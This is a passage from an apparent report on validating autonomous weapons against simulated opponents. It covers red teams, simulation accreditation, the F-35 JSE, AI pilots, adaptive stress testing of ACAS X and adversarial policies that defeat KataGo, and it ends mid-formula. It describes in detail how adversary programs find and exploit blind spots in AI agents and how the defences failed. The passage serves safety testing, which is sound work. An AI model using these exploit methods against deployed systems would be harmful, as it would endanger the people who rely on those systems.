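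Reinforcement learning can free the red agent from manuals and recordings, but someone still has to choose its rewards. Suppose the agent earns 10 points for destroying a radar and loses 1 point for each drone it uses up. An attack that uses up 15 drones and is certain to succeed scores 10 − 15 = −5, so the agent learns to avoid it. An opponent with cheaper drones might value each one at 0.2 points. The same attack would then score 10 − 3 = 7, and the opponent would make it. A developer who watches the agent hold back may conclude that mass attacks don't work, when the agent held back because of the penalty the developer set for losing a drone.

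An agent with the right rewards is still limited by the simulator it trains in. If the simulator has no couriers, the agent will never learn to send one. It may also learn tactics that work only because of a fault in the simulator. In the Millennium Challenge simulation, a red agent could have learned to rely on air-launched missiles because Blue was unable to shoot them down.

If the developer trains the weapon in the same simulator as the red agent, good results may hide the simulator's flaws. For example, if radio links never fail in the simulator, the red agent won't learn to attack them and the weapon won't learn to operate without them. The weapon could then beat every version of the agent and still fail against an opponent with a jammer.

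### Changing who plays the enemy

An independent red team is one remedy. Kernan said he had brought in Van Riper for being controversial, and Van Riper found an attack that Blue's staff had not expected. But he lost his independence when the exercise director overruled him. A red team could stay more independent if it reported to someone above the organisers, and if the organisers had to record its results before changing anything. It might still misrepresent the enemy. Van Riper, for example, had spent his career in the American military and probably knew its weaknesses better than most foreign generals would.

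Cash wanted critics to start work much earlier. He used "red team" only for people who criticize an idea from the day its author begins writing, and "opposing force" for those who fight in the exercise. Early critics cost little because they need no ships or aircraft, but they can show only that a tactic might work.

Foreign operators bring habits that the home force doesn't share, particularly if they come from a country at war. In May 2025, Ukrainian drone operators played the enemy in Hedgehog 2025, an exercise in Estonia with troops from several NATO countries. The Wall Street Journal reported in February 2026 that a team of about ten Ukrainians had mock-destroyed 17 armoured vehicles and carried out 30 strikes on other targets in roughly half a day.

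That result suggests that the NATO units were poorly prepared for drones, but the strikes were simulated, so the totals depend on how the exercise scored a hit. The totals also don't show how much combat experience contributed. To find out, the organisers would have to repeat the attack with a local team flying the same drones. The operators had learned to fight Russia with Ukrainian equipment and software. They may understand Russian methods better than most NATO soldiers, but they don't fight as Russian units do.

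Looser rules would let a red team use more of its ideas. Kernan preferred to try out concepts in simulation, where organisers can stop a battle, reset it and run it again without wasting the troops' time. They could let Red play freely there first, record the result and then script the live part so that the troops get their training. The opening of Millennium Challenge is some evidence that this would be worthwhile, since even a partly restricted Red surprised Blue's staff. But free play only allows more of the tactics the red team has already thought of, so in the air-base example it would permit the decoys but would not lead anyone to think of the lorry.

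AI-generated opponents could help with that, because a program can try far more tactics than a group of officers can and has no career to protect. When the program finds a tactic that works, people can examine it and try it on a range. The weapon's overall score against the generated opponents is much weaker evidence of how it would perform against the real adversary. A developer whose weapon beats 990 of 1,000 opponents could raise the score to 9,990 out of 10,000 by adding 9,000 slight variations on opponents it already beats.

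## How faithful a simulated opponent can be

A generated opponent fights inside a simulation, so a weapon's score against it also depends on the rest of the simulation. Engineers build combat simulations from several layers of models, and they have much better evidence for some layers than for others.

| Layer | Something it has to get right | Real data that can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Physics | How much speed a missile loses in a turn | Flights of one's own missile |
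| Sensors | How far away a radar detects a small drone | Range trials with a similar drone |
| Communications | How often a message gets through jamming | Range trials with one's own radios and jammers |
| Opponent's equipment | How tightly an enemy missile can turn | Radar tracks, wreckage and captured examples |
| Opponent's decisions | When an enemy drone breaks off its attack | Before a war, nothing comparable |

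Developers can check the first three layers on a range as often as their budget allows, provided the result doesn't depend on enemy equipment. A radio model that matches trials with an American jammer may still be wrong about a Russian one. The quality of the evidence about the opponent's equipment depends on what analysts have recorded or captured.

Testers cannot check a simulated opponent's decisions against the real enemy's before war, because neither peacetime exercises nor recordings from earlier wars show how the enemy would respond to the weapon under test.

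A simulator that gets the opponent's decisions wrong can produce a wrong result even if every other layer is right. Suppose a missile hits 95 per cent of drones that hold their course and 30 per cent of drones that turn away early, and the simulator reproduces both figures exactly. If one in ten simulated drones turns early but eight in ten real drones do, the simulated hit rate is 88.5 per cent (0.9 × 95 + 0.1 × 30), while the real rate is 43 per cent (0.2 × 95 + 0.8 × 30).

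### What accreditation covers

The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.102* (2024) governs simulations, including models of threats, whose results are used in place of live data in operational tests. Modellers must verify and validate a simulation before the test agency accredits it for a particular use.

The agency must first decide how much uncertainty it will accept. The modellers predict the result of a live test, compare it with the actual result and correct the model. The agency can accredit the simulation only for the conditions in which this checking is complete. Under the manual, modellers also may not validate a model with the data they used to build it.

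A model should be validated on data that wasn't used to build it. This is easy for one's own missile, because engineers can fire another one, but harder for an opponent's decisions. If analysts have recordings of only twelve encounters with an enemy drone, they need to hold some back. They could build the model from eight and use the other four to check whether it predicts how the drone responded to the weapons it faced in those encounters.

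The manual tells testers to collect live data in a way that minimizes extrapolation. Where they have no live data, they can vary the model's inputs to see which ones matter, compare it with a more detailed model or ask experts. The manual warns that this lack of data may prevent accreditation altogether. It also lets testers extrapolate from physical law if they understand the model's limitations and quantify the uncertainty.

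Physical law helps because it limits how quickly a model can go wrong. Let *x*₀ be a tested condition, *x* an untested one and *e* the simulator's error at *x*₀. If engineers know that the error can grow by at most *M* for each unit of distance from the tested condition, then

error at *x* ≤ *e* + *M* × |*x* − *x*₀|

For example, if a simulator predicts a missile's flight time over 20 kilometres to within 0.1 seconds, and the error grows by at most 0.05 seconds for each additional kilometre, its prediction for 30 kilometres is off by at most 0.6 seconds.

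Nobody can supply an *M* for an opponent's decisions. Suppose an enemy drone detects incoming missiles at 20 kilometres, and in every recording the missile closes at 500 metres per second and the drone turns away when it is 10 kilometres off. The drone might be programmed to turn at that distance, or to turn 20 seconds after detection. Both rules fit every recording, so a simulator with the wrong rule would pass every comparison with them. Against a new missile that closes at 900 metres per second, a drone using the distance rule would turn about 11 seconds before the missile would reach it. Under the timing rule, it would turn when the missile is 2 kilometres away, with about 2 seconds left.

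Another recording would help only if the missile flew at a speed other than 500 metres per second, and the tester can't arrange for the enemy drone to meet a faster missile before a war.

The manual distinguishes statistical uncertainty, which shrinks as samples accumulate, from systematic uncertainty, which it attributes to "unknown but constant errors". An error about an opponent's decisions is systematic, but it need not be constant, because the opponent may respond differently to each change in the weapon. The manual requires numerical estimates of both kinds of uncertainty, even where comparison with live data is impossible, and it permits rough educated guesses. This at least makes modellers state how unsure they are. But a guessed margin of error for an enemy's tactics may appear in the same report as a measured one for a missile's speed, and a reader could easily give them equal weight.

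### The F-35's simulated war

The Joint Simulation Environment (JSE) at Patuxent River in Maryland shows what it takes to accredit a large combat simulation. The Pentagon needed it to finish the F-35's operational tests. Although the F-35 has a pilot, its testers, like those of an autonomous weapon, could not fly it against Russian or Chinese air defences.

Test ranges could not reproduce modern threats in realistic numbers. In *Joint Simulation Environment*, a presentation for the Navy's air systems command, Smith (2018) said that a "significant percentage" of the test points could not be flown on open-air ranges. Even modest trials strained the available equipment. DOT&E reported for fiscal year 2020 that the programme had moved 13 of its 16 radar emulators from Nevada to California to prepare for four electronic-attack trials. In the same report, DOT&E called the Joint Simulation Environment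 (JSE) the only adequate venue for evaluating the F-35 "other than actual combat against near-peer adversaries".

Pilots in the JSE sit in mock cockpits and fly a model called F-35-in-a-Box through a digital battlespace of terrain, weapons and enemy defences. The simulator was originally due by the end of 2017, but in 2020 testers were still finding problems in how several of the models interacted. Such problems can occur even when each model works well alone.

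Officials accredited the JSE "with limitations" on 1 September 2023, five years and eight months after the original deadline. According to DOT&E's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter (JSF)*, the simulator still had 65 known deficiencies, some in its threat models. DOT&E reviewed the workarounds and judged that the testing would be adequate. The test team then ran all 64 planned trials, finishing on 21 September, according to Breaking Defense's *F-35 program completes key combat simulations, could pave way for full-rate production* (2023). Eleven trials involved defending against enemy aircraft, 22 involved stopping cruise missiles, and 31 combined attacks on aircraft, ground targets and air defences.

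The F-35's tests also included 89 open-air mission trials and 75 live weapon events. Douglas Schmidt, then the Pentagon's director of operational testing, told a House subcommittee in April 2024 that the whole programme was adequate to evaluate the aircraft "in the operational scenarios and conditions directed" by the test plans (Schmidt 2024). He was assessing the tests, and the results on the F-35's effectiveness are classified. The watchdog group Project On Government Oversight (POGO) obtained a copy of the test report, but POGO's *F-35 Testing Report Reveals Problems with Production Decisions* says the overall conclusions are redacted. The Pentagon approved full-rate production in March 2024.

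The open-air flights were also meant to help validate the simulator. DOT&E had warned in 2020 that without such data the JSE might misrepresent the F-35's performance and mislead Congress. Flight data can correct the simulated F-35, but they are much less useful for checking the simulated enemy, because the aircraft on the range faced emulators. If the emulators and the simulator's threat models draw on the same intelligence, they can match each other and both be wrong about the real radar.

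Even the American side of the simulation needed care. According to the test report, as quoted by POGO, every F-35A sortie used an aircraft whose stealth fell short of the required standard. A simulator that gives every F-35A the required stealth will make it harder to detect than the aircraft flown in those sorties.

The JSE has cockpits for the opposing side, so people can make some of the enemy's decisions. They can surprise an F-35 pilot in ways a script can't, but they may also be prone to the mirror-imaging that affects other red teams. General Mark Kelly, then head of the Air Force's Air Combat Command, told reporters in 2023 that the JSE had "proven to be very accurate" and that he was "confident, not positive" that it would provide the lessons needed on Chinese and Russian air defences. Those defences had not yet fought an F-35, so no one could have proved that the JSE accurately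 simulated how they would.

Accreditation also applies to a particular version of the aircraft. The model for the F-35's next tested software version must be validated again, with accreditation planned for early fiscal year 2027, according to DOT&E's *F-35 Lightning II*. A year earlier, DOT&E had expected accreditation in fiscal year 2026.

### AI pilots in simulators and in the air

The AlphaDogfight Trials, which the Pentagon's research agency DARPA concluded in August 2020, left out most of these layers. Eight teams trained AI agents to fly simulated F-16s in close combat with guns. The winning agent, from a small company, Heron Systems, then beat an experienced Air Force F-16 pilot 5–0 in the simulator. The agents received exact information about the opponent's position and movement, so they did not have to find it with radar or track it through jamming. Both sides also flew the same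 type of aircraft, so the agent met no unfamiliar equipment.

The result is some evidence that an agent trained in simulation can cope with a human's decisions, since it had not trained against this pilot. But it comes from one pilot in five short fights with a single weapon. Heron's agent also relied on head-on gun attacks, which Air Force safety rules restrict in training because of the collision risk. The pilot therefore had less practice against them than an enemy without those rules might have.

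DARPA and the Air Force later moved AI agents into a real aircraft, the X-62A, a modified F-16 with safety pilots aboard. The agents first flew it in December 2022, and in September 2023 it flew mock dogfights against a crewed F-16. DARPA announced in April 2024 that the teams had changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 test flights, but it did not say which aircraft won the dogfights.

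The software changes suggest how much work it took to get from simulator to aircraft, but the number of changed lines doesn't show how many changes corrected errors in the simulation. Engineers could see where the aircraft behaved differently from the simulator, change the software and fly again. They could not make the same comparison for an enemy pilot, because an American flew the other F-16.

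These two gaps can be written separately. Let *V*(sim, imitation) be an agent's chance of winning in the simulator against an imitation opponent, *V*(aircraft, imitation) its chance in a real aircraft against the same kind of opponent, and *V*(aircraft, enemy) its chance against the real enemy. Then

*V*(sim, imitation) − *V*(aircraft, enemy) = [*V*(sim, imitation) − *V*(aircraft, imitation)] + [*V*(aircraft, imitation) − *V*(aircraft, enemy)]

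The X-62A flights provide data on the gap between simulator and aircraft, which is the term in the first pair of brackets. Suppose an agent wins 90 per cent of fights in the simulator and 70 per cent in the air. If engineers raise the second figure to 90, they have closed that gap. The agent's win rate against the real enemy could still be the same as against the imitation opponent or 60 points lower, and more flights against an American F-16 would not show which.

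Sweden's Saab and Germany's Helsing took a similar step over longer distances in 2025. Saab said Helsing's Centaur agent had controlled a Gripen E fighter on three flights between 28 May and 3 June, manoeuvring for combat beyond visual range and telling the pilot when to fire. On the last flight, the opponent was a real Gripen D. The agent depends more on sensors at such distances, so the flights tested more of the simulation than a close dogfight would. But the Gripen D is an older version of the same Swedish fighter.

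### Simulated adversaries made with AI

The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 includes accelerating the development of AI-aided simulation, according to the Washington Examiner's *Understanding the Pentagon's push to become an 'AI-first fighting force'*. One of the strategy's priority projects is Ender's Foundry. RealClearPolicy's *AI in an Age of Humanity* (2026) links the name to *Ender's Game*, a novel about a boy who fights a real war while believing it is a simulation. The Pentagon has published little detail about the project, so outsiders can't yet judge how it would validate a simulated enemy.

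Companies that sell simulated opponents make claims of varying strength. Vannevar Labs builds AI models of adversary behaviour, and its engineer Erik Rozi says in *Vannevar Engineering Case Study* (2025) that these systems generate "plausible possibilities" planners might not otherwise consider. That is a reasonable aim for planning, but a tester can't learn from them how often the enemy would choose each possibility, if ever.

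Lockheed Martin's AI Fight Club lets other companies test their AI in simulations that meet Pentagon standards, according to The Washington Times (2025). That could stop a company from testing its product in an easy simulator it built itself. But simulations are accredited for a stated use, so one approved for testing whether an AI can fly an aircraft might not be approved for predicting how an enemy would respond to it.

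*Playing the Adversary* (Wolfe, 2026), a university study, evaluates an AI-powered adversary in a wargame about a NATO crisis in the Arctic and asks whether such a system can behave realistically and coherently. Coherence is easier to judge. Reviewers can read the record of a game and notice, for instance, that the AI ordered a withdrawal and then attacked from the base it had just abandoned. To judge realism, they need to know what the real government would have done. Experts can offer an opinion, but if the AI learned from the writings of similar experts, their agreement with it is weak evidence of realism.

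Buyers may also have less independent help checking such claims. The Brennan Center's *Business of Military AI* says the Pentagon has sharply cut back its agency-wide efforts to test and evaluate major weapons. *Agentic Warfare*, by the vendor Scale AI, urges much more experimentation with AI in wargames and calls for common standards and rigorous evaluation from the start.

During a war, developers could test a simulated adversary's decisions by recording the model's predictions before each enemy raid and comparing them with what happens. For example, the model might predict a 70 per cent chance that the drones will attack radars first. If the enemy did so in about 70 of 100 raids that received this prediction, developers would have some reason to trust the model. They would have to keep checking, and could extend that trust only to raids against the defences in place at the time.

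## Automated search for opponent behaviour that causes failure

Developers who can't predict an opponent's decisions can still look for decisions that would defeat their weapon. A computer can do much of this search by simulating the weapon against one opponent behaviour after another, using each result to choose the next.

### Measuring how close a run came to failure

Engineers call this kind of search falsification. It starts from a stated requirement and looks for inputs or opponent behaviour that make the system violate it. Suppose a gun guards a fuel depot and must destroy every attacking drone before it comes within 300 metres. For each simulated attack, the tester takes the smallest distance that any drone reached and calculates

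margin = smallest distance − 300 metres

If the closest drone reaches 420 metres, the margin above the 300-metre limit is 120 metres. If it reaches 310 metres, the margin is 10 metres. A negative margin means the gun has failed. Engineers usually call this margin robustness, which Stanford AI Lab's *Black Box Safety Validation* describes as a measure of how close a run is to violating the requirement. Counting passes would treat the two attacks as equal. A falsification program concentrates on the attack with the 10-metre margin, flies the drone a little lower or turns it a second later, and keeps any change that reduces the margin further.

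According to Waga's *Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Robustness-Guided Black-Box Checking* (2020), industrial systems are often too large and complex for exhaustive verification, so engineers use lighter methods like this one. The method works best when the margin shrinks gradually on the way to a failure. If the gun's software crashes only when two drones cross in front of its radar at the same instant, every other attack may leave a wide margin, and the program then has no shrinking margin to follow toward the crash.

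### Adaptive stress testing

A falsification program can also find failures of little use to a designer. In a driving simulator, for example, it can always make an oncoming car swerve across the road at the last moment. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) therefore searches for the most probable route to a failure.

Their simulator contains the system under test and its surroundings. Anything in the surroundings that varies by chance, such as the wind or another pilot's steering, is a disturbance, and the testers supply a model of how probable each disturbance is. A learning agent then takes over from chance. At each time step it chooses a disturbance *x*, the simulator moves on to its next state *s*, and the agent receives a reward:

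- log *p*(*x* | *s*) for each step along the way, where *p* is the probability of that disturbance in that state
- a large bonus *R* if the run ends in a failure
- −*d* if the run ends without one, where *d* is the distance by which it missed

The score uses logarithms because a learning agent maximizes a sum, while the probability of a whole route is the product of the probabilities of its steps. The logarithm of that product equals the sum of the steps' logarithms. For example, three steps with probabilities of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.2 have a combined probability of 0.01, and their natural logarithms add up to −4.6. Steps with probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.001 have a combined probability of 0.00081 and a sum of −7.1. If both routes end in failure and the bonus is 100, they score 95.4 and 92.9, so the scoring favours the more probable one. A run that misses by 200 feet scores below −200, so finding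 a failure matters more to the score than finding a probable route.

The agent doesn't need access to the system's internals. Lee and colleagues had it choose the seeds for the simulator's random-number generator, because the same seeds always produce the same run. The agent built a tree of the choices it had tried, returning most often to branches that had scored well and sometimes trying ones it had rarely explored. The method suits software that a manufacturer supplies without source code, but the tester still needs a working copy.

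### Near-collisions with ACAS X

Lee and colleagues used the method on prototypes of ACAS X, a system that warns pilots of a possible collision and tells them to climb or descend. The US Federal Aviation Administration was developing ACAS X to replace an older system, TCAS. They counted a near mid-air collision as a failure, meaning that two aircraft came within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. They took the probabilities from a statistical model of how pilots fly, based on radar data from across US airspace. The simulated pilots obeyed each first instruction five seconds after receiving it, and the agent controlled how they flew when they weren't following an instruction.

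The agent found near-collisions in 18 of 100 two-aircraft encounters and 25 of 100 three-aircraft encounters. The encounters began in positions likely to lead to a collision and the agent then steered towards one, so these figures are not failure rates. In ordinary simulations of about six million encounters, the probability of a near-collision with ACAS X was about 1.7 in 10,000. Random simulation with the same computing time as the agent found no near-collisions in the two-aircraft encounters.

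Some of the three-aircraft failures were examples of pure interaction risk, since no unit had malfunctioned. ACAS X units exchange messages in pairs to settle which aircraft climbs and which descends. An aircraft that receives conflicting messages from two others normally stays level while they fly around it. In the cases the agent found, all three aircraft received conflicting messages, so they got the same instruction and kept closing on one another. The developers already knew of the problem and were working on it, which suggests that the agent was finding real weaknesses. It could find them because the testers had the software for all three aircraft.

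They also ran ACAS X and TCAS side by side from 2,700 starting positions, rewarding the agent when one system failed and the other did not. The agent found 28 routes, from 10 starting positions, on which only ACAS X failed, and 39 routes, from 22 starting positions, on which only TCAS failed. This agrees with ordinary simulations, in which ACAS X reduced the probability of a near-collision by between 17 and 54 per cent. The 28 cases showed where ACAS X was worse, despite being safer overall. It gives fewer unnecessary warnings partly by waiting longer to warn, and in some fast climbs and descents it waited too long.

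### When an enemy chooses the disturbances

In some of the two-aircraft failures, the aircraft flew level at different heights until one suddenly climbed or dived towards the other just before they passed. Lee and colleagues judged this extremely unlikely because pilots don't normally fly that way, and guarding against it would have caused more unnecessary warnings. Their judgement is reasonable for airliners, but someone programming an attack drone might choose the same manoeuvre because it leaves the defender no time to respond.

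An enemy's behaviour has no stable frequency for the probability term to measure. Radar records show how often airline pilots climb suddenly, and that frequency is fairly stable because pilots aren't trying to defeat the software. An enemy might never use a sudden dive before learning that it works, then use it in every attack. A search that favours probable routes could therefore rank the enemy's best tactic last.

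A tester can replace probability with what the opponent is able to do and what it would cost:

score of a failure = *R* − λ × cost to the opponent

Here λ is the weight given to cost. Suppose two attacks get past the gun at the fuel depot. One uses 40 simple drones at $5,000 each, for a total of $200,000. The other uses six of the same drones, for $30,000, running software that lets them dive together. The six-drone attack scores higher, but it is possible only if the enemy has that software. So a tester who scores attacks by cost instead of probability still has to guess what software the enemy has.

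A short search of the literature found no published use of adaptive stress testing on a weapon. Even in recent drone research that involves no enemy, researchers have used substitutes for probability. *Revealing Safety-Critical Scenarios for UTM via Transformer* (2026) describes a search for failures in software that manages drone traffic. The researchers considered it largely infeasible to model the system's complete dynamics, so they rewarded their agent for pushing the system towards instability. *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Robust Control of Fixed-Wing Aircraft under Model Uncertainty* (2025) describes a small drone that learned to follow a path while an adversary altered its simulated aerodynamics, but only up to a set rate. Engineers can check a limit like that in flight tests, but they have no such check for a limit on an enemy's tactics.

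An adversary trained without limits may learn something pointless. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) describes a coin-collecting game in which adversaries reduced every program's score to zero by collecting no coins themselves. The paper therefore allows only "rational" adversaries, whose play has to make sense for some partner. One of these still cut a program's reward to 4.6, compared with 240 when the program played with a copy of itself. The restriction is reasonable in a game with a known payoff, but in war the tester would again be guessing what losses the enemy will accept.

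Testers can rely less on the guess by raising the limit in steps, as with parametric targets in missile defence, and recording where the gun first fails. But this works only for abilities they thought to include and can put on a scale.

### Self-play and exploitability

Self-play avoids some of this guesswork about tactics. A program plays against copies of itself, so its opponent improves as it does. Developers don't have to write the opponent's tactics, but they still write the rules and set what each side can do. *AgilePE* (2026), a project on drones that chase and evade each other, notes that drones trained against scripted opponents typically cope badly with new tactics, and that self-play has become the usual alternative.

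In simple self-play, the two copies can cycle through the same tactics, each dropping one as soon as the other learns to beat it, or one copy can become too weak to provide useful practice. Developers reduce these problems by keeping a pool of earlier versions as opponents and training the program most often against those it finds hardest to beat.

To judge the result, they need to know how the finished program would do against an opponent built specially to beat it. Exploitability measures this. Let *v*(π, σ) be the chance that strategy π succeeds against opponent σ, and let *v*\* be the best chance that any strategy can guarantee against every opponent. Then

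exploitability of π = *v*\* − min over σ of *v*(π, σ)

The enemy can jam only one channel at a time on the weapon with two radio channels. A fleet split equally between the channels hits 55 per cent of the time whatever the enemy does. No other choice guarantees more, so the equal split has an exploitability of zero. A fleet that always uses channel A hits only 20 per cent of the time once the enemy jams A, so its exploitability is 35 percentage points, the difference between the two rates.

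With two channels, anyone can check every enemy choice. Go has about 10¹⁷² possible positions, so for games of that size researchers instead freeze the program so that it stops learning, then train a second program, the adversary, solely to beat it. If *v*\* is 55 per cent and the adversary holds the program to 30 per cent, the program's exploitability is at least 25 percentage points. It could be higher, because a better adversary might hold the program below 30 per cent.

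*Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a test of programs that play a two-player game. Researchers had trained them in a league of opponents, a method meant to make them harder to exploit, but a newly trained adversary still beat them about 94 per cent of the time.

### How weak players beat a superhuman Go program

The most thorough published tests of this kind concern KataGo, a program that plays the board game Go far better than any human. Go players take turns placing stones to surround territory, and capture groups of enemy stones by enclosing them. KataGo learned by playing against itself for more than 15,000 GPU-days (days of computing on one Nvidia V100 processor). It can search ahead before each move, and researchers measure this search in "visits", roughly the number of positions it examines.

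In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained adversaries against a frozen copy of KataGo. The adversaries started from random play and faced steadily stronger versions of KataGo. An adversary could use KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies when planning its moves.

The researchers' first adversary was trained with 20.4 GPU-days of compute, 0.13 per cent of the compute used to train KataGo, and won 99.9 per cent of games against KataGo playing without search. It won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. When the researchers prevented KataGo from passing until a pass could not change the result, the adversary lost the next 1,000 games.

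They trained a second adversary against this corrected version, using about 14 per cent of the compute used to train KataGo. It exploited an unrelated weakness: it got KataGo to form a large ring of stones, then surrounded and captured the ring. The adversary won all 1,048 games when the corrected KataGo played without search, and 95.7 per cent when KataGo used 4,096 visits a move, enough to make it much stronger than the best humans. Even at ten million visits a move, which take over an hour on good home hardware, the original KataGo lost 72 per cent of 50 games.

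Both adversaries were poor at Go and lost to human amateurs, who don't have KataGo's blind spots. For most of a typical lost game, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at over 99 per cent, and often the estimate dropped only one move before it lost the ring. A search guided by that estimate would have rated KataGo as comfortably ahead almost until the end.

Skilled players had used KataGo since 2019, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, none had exploited either weakness before a program built to look for failures found both.

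### Three defences and their results

In December 2022, KataGo's developer began starting 0.08 per cent of the program's training games from positions in which the ring attack was under way. By May 2023 the old adversary had almost stopped winning. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary for another 1,155 GPU-days, and it used a slightly different ring attack to win 47 per cent of games against the improved KataGo at 4,096 visits.

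Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested whether stronger defences would do better. They began with later versions of KataGo that had more than twice as much of this training. The December 2023 version lost to two new adversaries, one using a ring attack and the other using a new trick in which KataGo gives away two stones for no reason and cannot legally take one back. KataGo's developer added positions from both attacks to the training in February 2024, but another ring attack beat the May version.

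Over nine rounds, the researchers also trained KataGo to beat the latest adversary and then trained the adversary to beat the new KataGo. The final KataGo usually beat all the earlier adversaries, but it often lost to the last one and to another adversary trained separately.

Finally, they tested whether the type of neural network was at fault. KataGo's network works mainly by combining small neighbouring patches of the board, so it might misjudge a large ring. They trained a new Go program with a vision transformer, a type of network that can relate distant parts of the board directly. It played at roughly the level of top human players but also lost to a ring attack. The original adversary, which had never played the new program before, won 2.5 per cent of games against it at 512 visits.

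| Program attacked | Adversary | Visits per move by the program | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, no defence | Ring | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Two-stone gift | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Ring, trained separately | 512 | 81% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Ring, from the last round | 65,536 | 42% |
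| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences helped somewhat. The December 2023 version lost only 27 per cent of games to the ring attack at 65,536 visits, according to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*. But training an attacker still took much less computing than training the program it attacked. The gift attack took 6 per cent as much, the separately trained ring attack less than 5 per cent, and the last adversary of the arms race 26 per cent.

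Tseng and colleagues could easily defend KataGo against any fixed attack but not against new ones. All nine adversaries in the arms race used rings that differed in details a human player would hardly notice, yet KataGo had to learn each variation almost from scratch. The researchers ruled out the type of network as the cause and suspect self-play, because a program that plays only copies of itself may never see the positions it misjudges. They suggest training against a more varied population of opponents, or updating the program while attackers are still learning to beat it. In the peer-reviewed version, published in 2025, they again reported that none of the three defences withstood adaptive attacks.

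Newer experiments in smaller games suggest that the problem isn't limited to Go. *When Actions Disappear* (2026) describes adversaries that remove some of a program's moves, much as a jammer might cut off a drone's radio. In versions of a simple poker game, removing well-chosen moves did 2.2 times as much damage as removing random ones when the game had 50 states, and 4.8 times as much when it had 5,531. The programs did not recover with further training, and attacks designed for one program also worked on others.

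### What a wartime opponent could copy

Wang and colleagues could run KataGo's network on any position as often as they liked, and KataGo never changed while they trained against it. An enemy may not have these advantages. An army that has met a weapon only in battle sees a few dozen of the weapon's decisions, in situations the army did not fully control, and the developer may update the software before the next encounter.

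This makes an attack harder but does not rule it out. If the enemy captures a drone and copies its network, it can query the copy as freely as the researchers queried KataGo. It could also practise on a similar system. The adversary program trained only on KataGo won just 6.1 per cent of games against another strong program, Leela Zero, and 3.5 per cent against a third, ELF OpenGo. People transferred the attack far more successfully. One of the researchers, an expert player, studied the adversary program's games and then, without computer help, won more than 90 per cent of his games against a highly ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He also beat Leela Zero.

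An attacker can also learn from the encounters themselves. *AlphaExploitem* (2026) describes a poker program that uses the history of a session to find and exploit an opponent's mistakes. Its developers assumed that flawed opponents don't adapt, an assumption that would fit a weapon whose software stays the same for months better than one whose software changes every week.

War also differs from Go in ways that could help either side. A Go player sees the whole board and can only place a stone or pass. A drone has to find its target through imperfect sensors, which gives an enemy more to interfere with, but an enemy who also sees poorly may be unable to set up a precise trap. A developer therefore can't use the KataGo win rates to estimate how often an enemy would beat a drone. But they do show that a system can perform excellently on average, even in a game where every opponent is trying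 to win, and still have a weakness that a poor player can exploit.

The developer's own team has free access to the weapon and can query it millions of times before an enemy sees it, so the team can look for weaknesses under better conditions than the enemy will have. But the team knows less than the enemy does about the enemy's equipment and tactics.

### When the search finds nothing

A failure found by the search proves that the simulated weapon can fail. The tester can replay the run from its seeds to study it and, if it is safe, stage it on a range to check that the fault is in the weapon and not in the simulator. One confirmed case refutes a claim that the weapon always meets its requirement.

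A search that finds no failure proves much less. Lee and colleagues found no near-collision in 82 of their two-aircraft encounters, and they could not tell whether none was possible or their agent had missed one. Each of those searches stopped after 2,000 simulated runs.

Stopping a search early can make a system look safer than it is, as the arms race with KataGo shows. After 1,401 GPU-days, the separately trained adversary was winning only 4 per cent of games against the final KataGo at 4,096 visits, and its progress had levelled off. A tester with only that result might have concluded that KataGo was nearly safe at that level of search. The adversary from the last round, which had more training and a different starting point, won 42 per cent of games against the same KataGo at sixteen times as many visits. It also beat three earlier versions that had seemed robust because their own adversaries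 had stopped improving.

A report of an unsuccessful search should therefore state what the simulated opponent could do, how many runs the tester made, how much computing they took and whether the adversary could query the weapon. Another team can then repeat the search with a different method or more computing. Neither search will find an attack that the simulator leaves out, such as the one from the delivery lorry.

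## What failure-free trials can prove about rare failures

To estimate a failure rate, testers draw trials at random from the conditions in which they expect to use the weapon, and count the failures. An automated search cannot give this rate, because the search program selects which attacks to try. Even if testers count no failures in the random trials, they can calculate how high the rate might still be.

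### How many trials a claim needs

Suppose a weapon fails in a fraction *p* of its engagements, and the trials are independent, meaning that the result of one doesn't change the odds in the next. One trial succeeds with probability 1 − *p*, so *n* trials all succeed with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Testers conventionally rule out any value of *p* that would make a clean run less than 5 per cent likely. The highest failure rate they cannot rule out solves (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives

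*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. After 20 clean firings, the formula gives an upper bound of 13.9 per cent on the weapon's failure rate in engagements. Showing a rate below 1 per cent takes 299 clean trials, and showing one below one in a million takes about 3 million. One failure in 20 firings raises the bound from 13.9 to 21.6 per cent.

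Testers call this 95 per cent confidence because a weapon with a failure rate above the bound would have had less than a 5 per cent chance of completing the trials without a failure. This does not mean that the rate has a 95 per cent chance of being below the bound, which also depends on how likely a rate that low was, given what was known before the trials.

An army could afford to fly a cheap drone 299 times, but a flight test of the American defence against intercontinental missiles costs at least $200 million, so 299 of them would cost about $60 billion. Simulation is much cheaper. At one second per engagement, a single computer could run 3 million engagements in 35 days, but the resulting failure rate would apply only to the simulated opponent.

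### Failure rates too low to test

Engineers first ran into this difficulty with software that people's lives depend on. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system allowed to fail with a probability of one in a billion during a ten-hour mission. Testers running one copy would wait an average of 10 billion hours, or more than a million years, to see one failure. With 10,000 copies, the average wait would still be 114 years.

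Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked what a clean record implies about the future. For an observer who starts with no opinion about the system, the chance that it runs for another *t* hours after *t*₀ hours without failure is

*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*)

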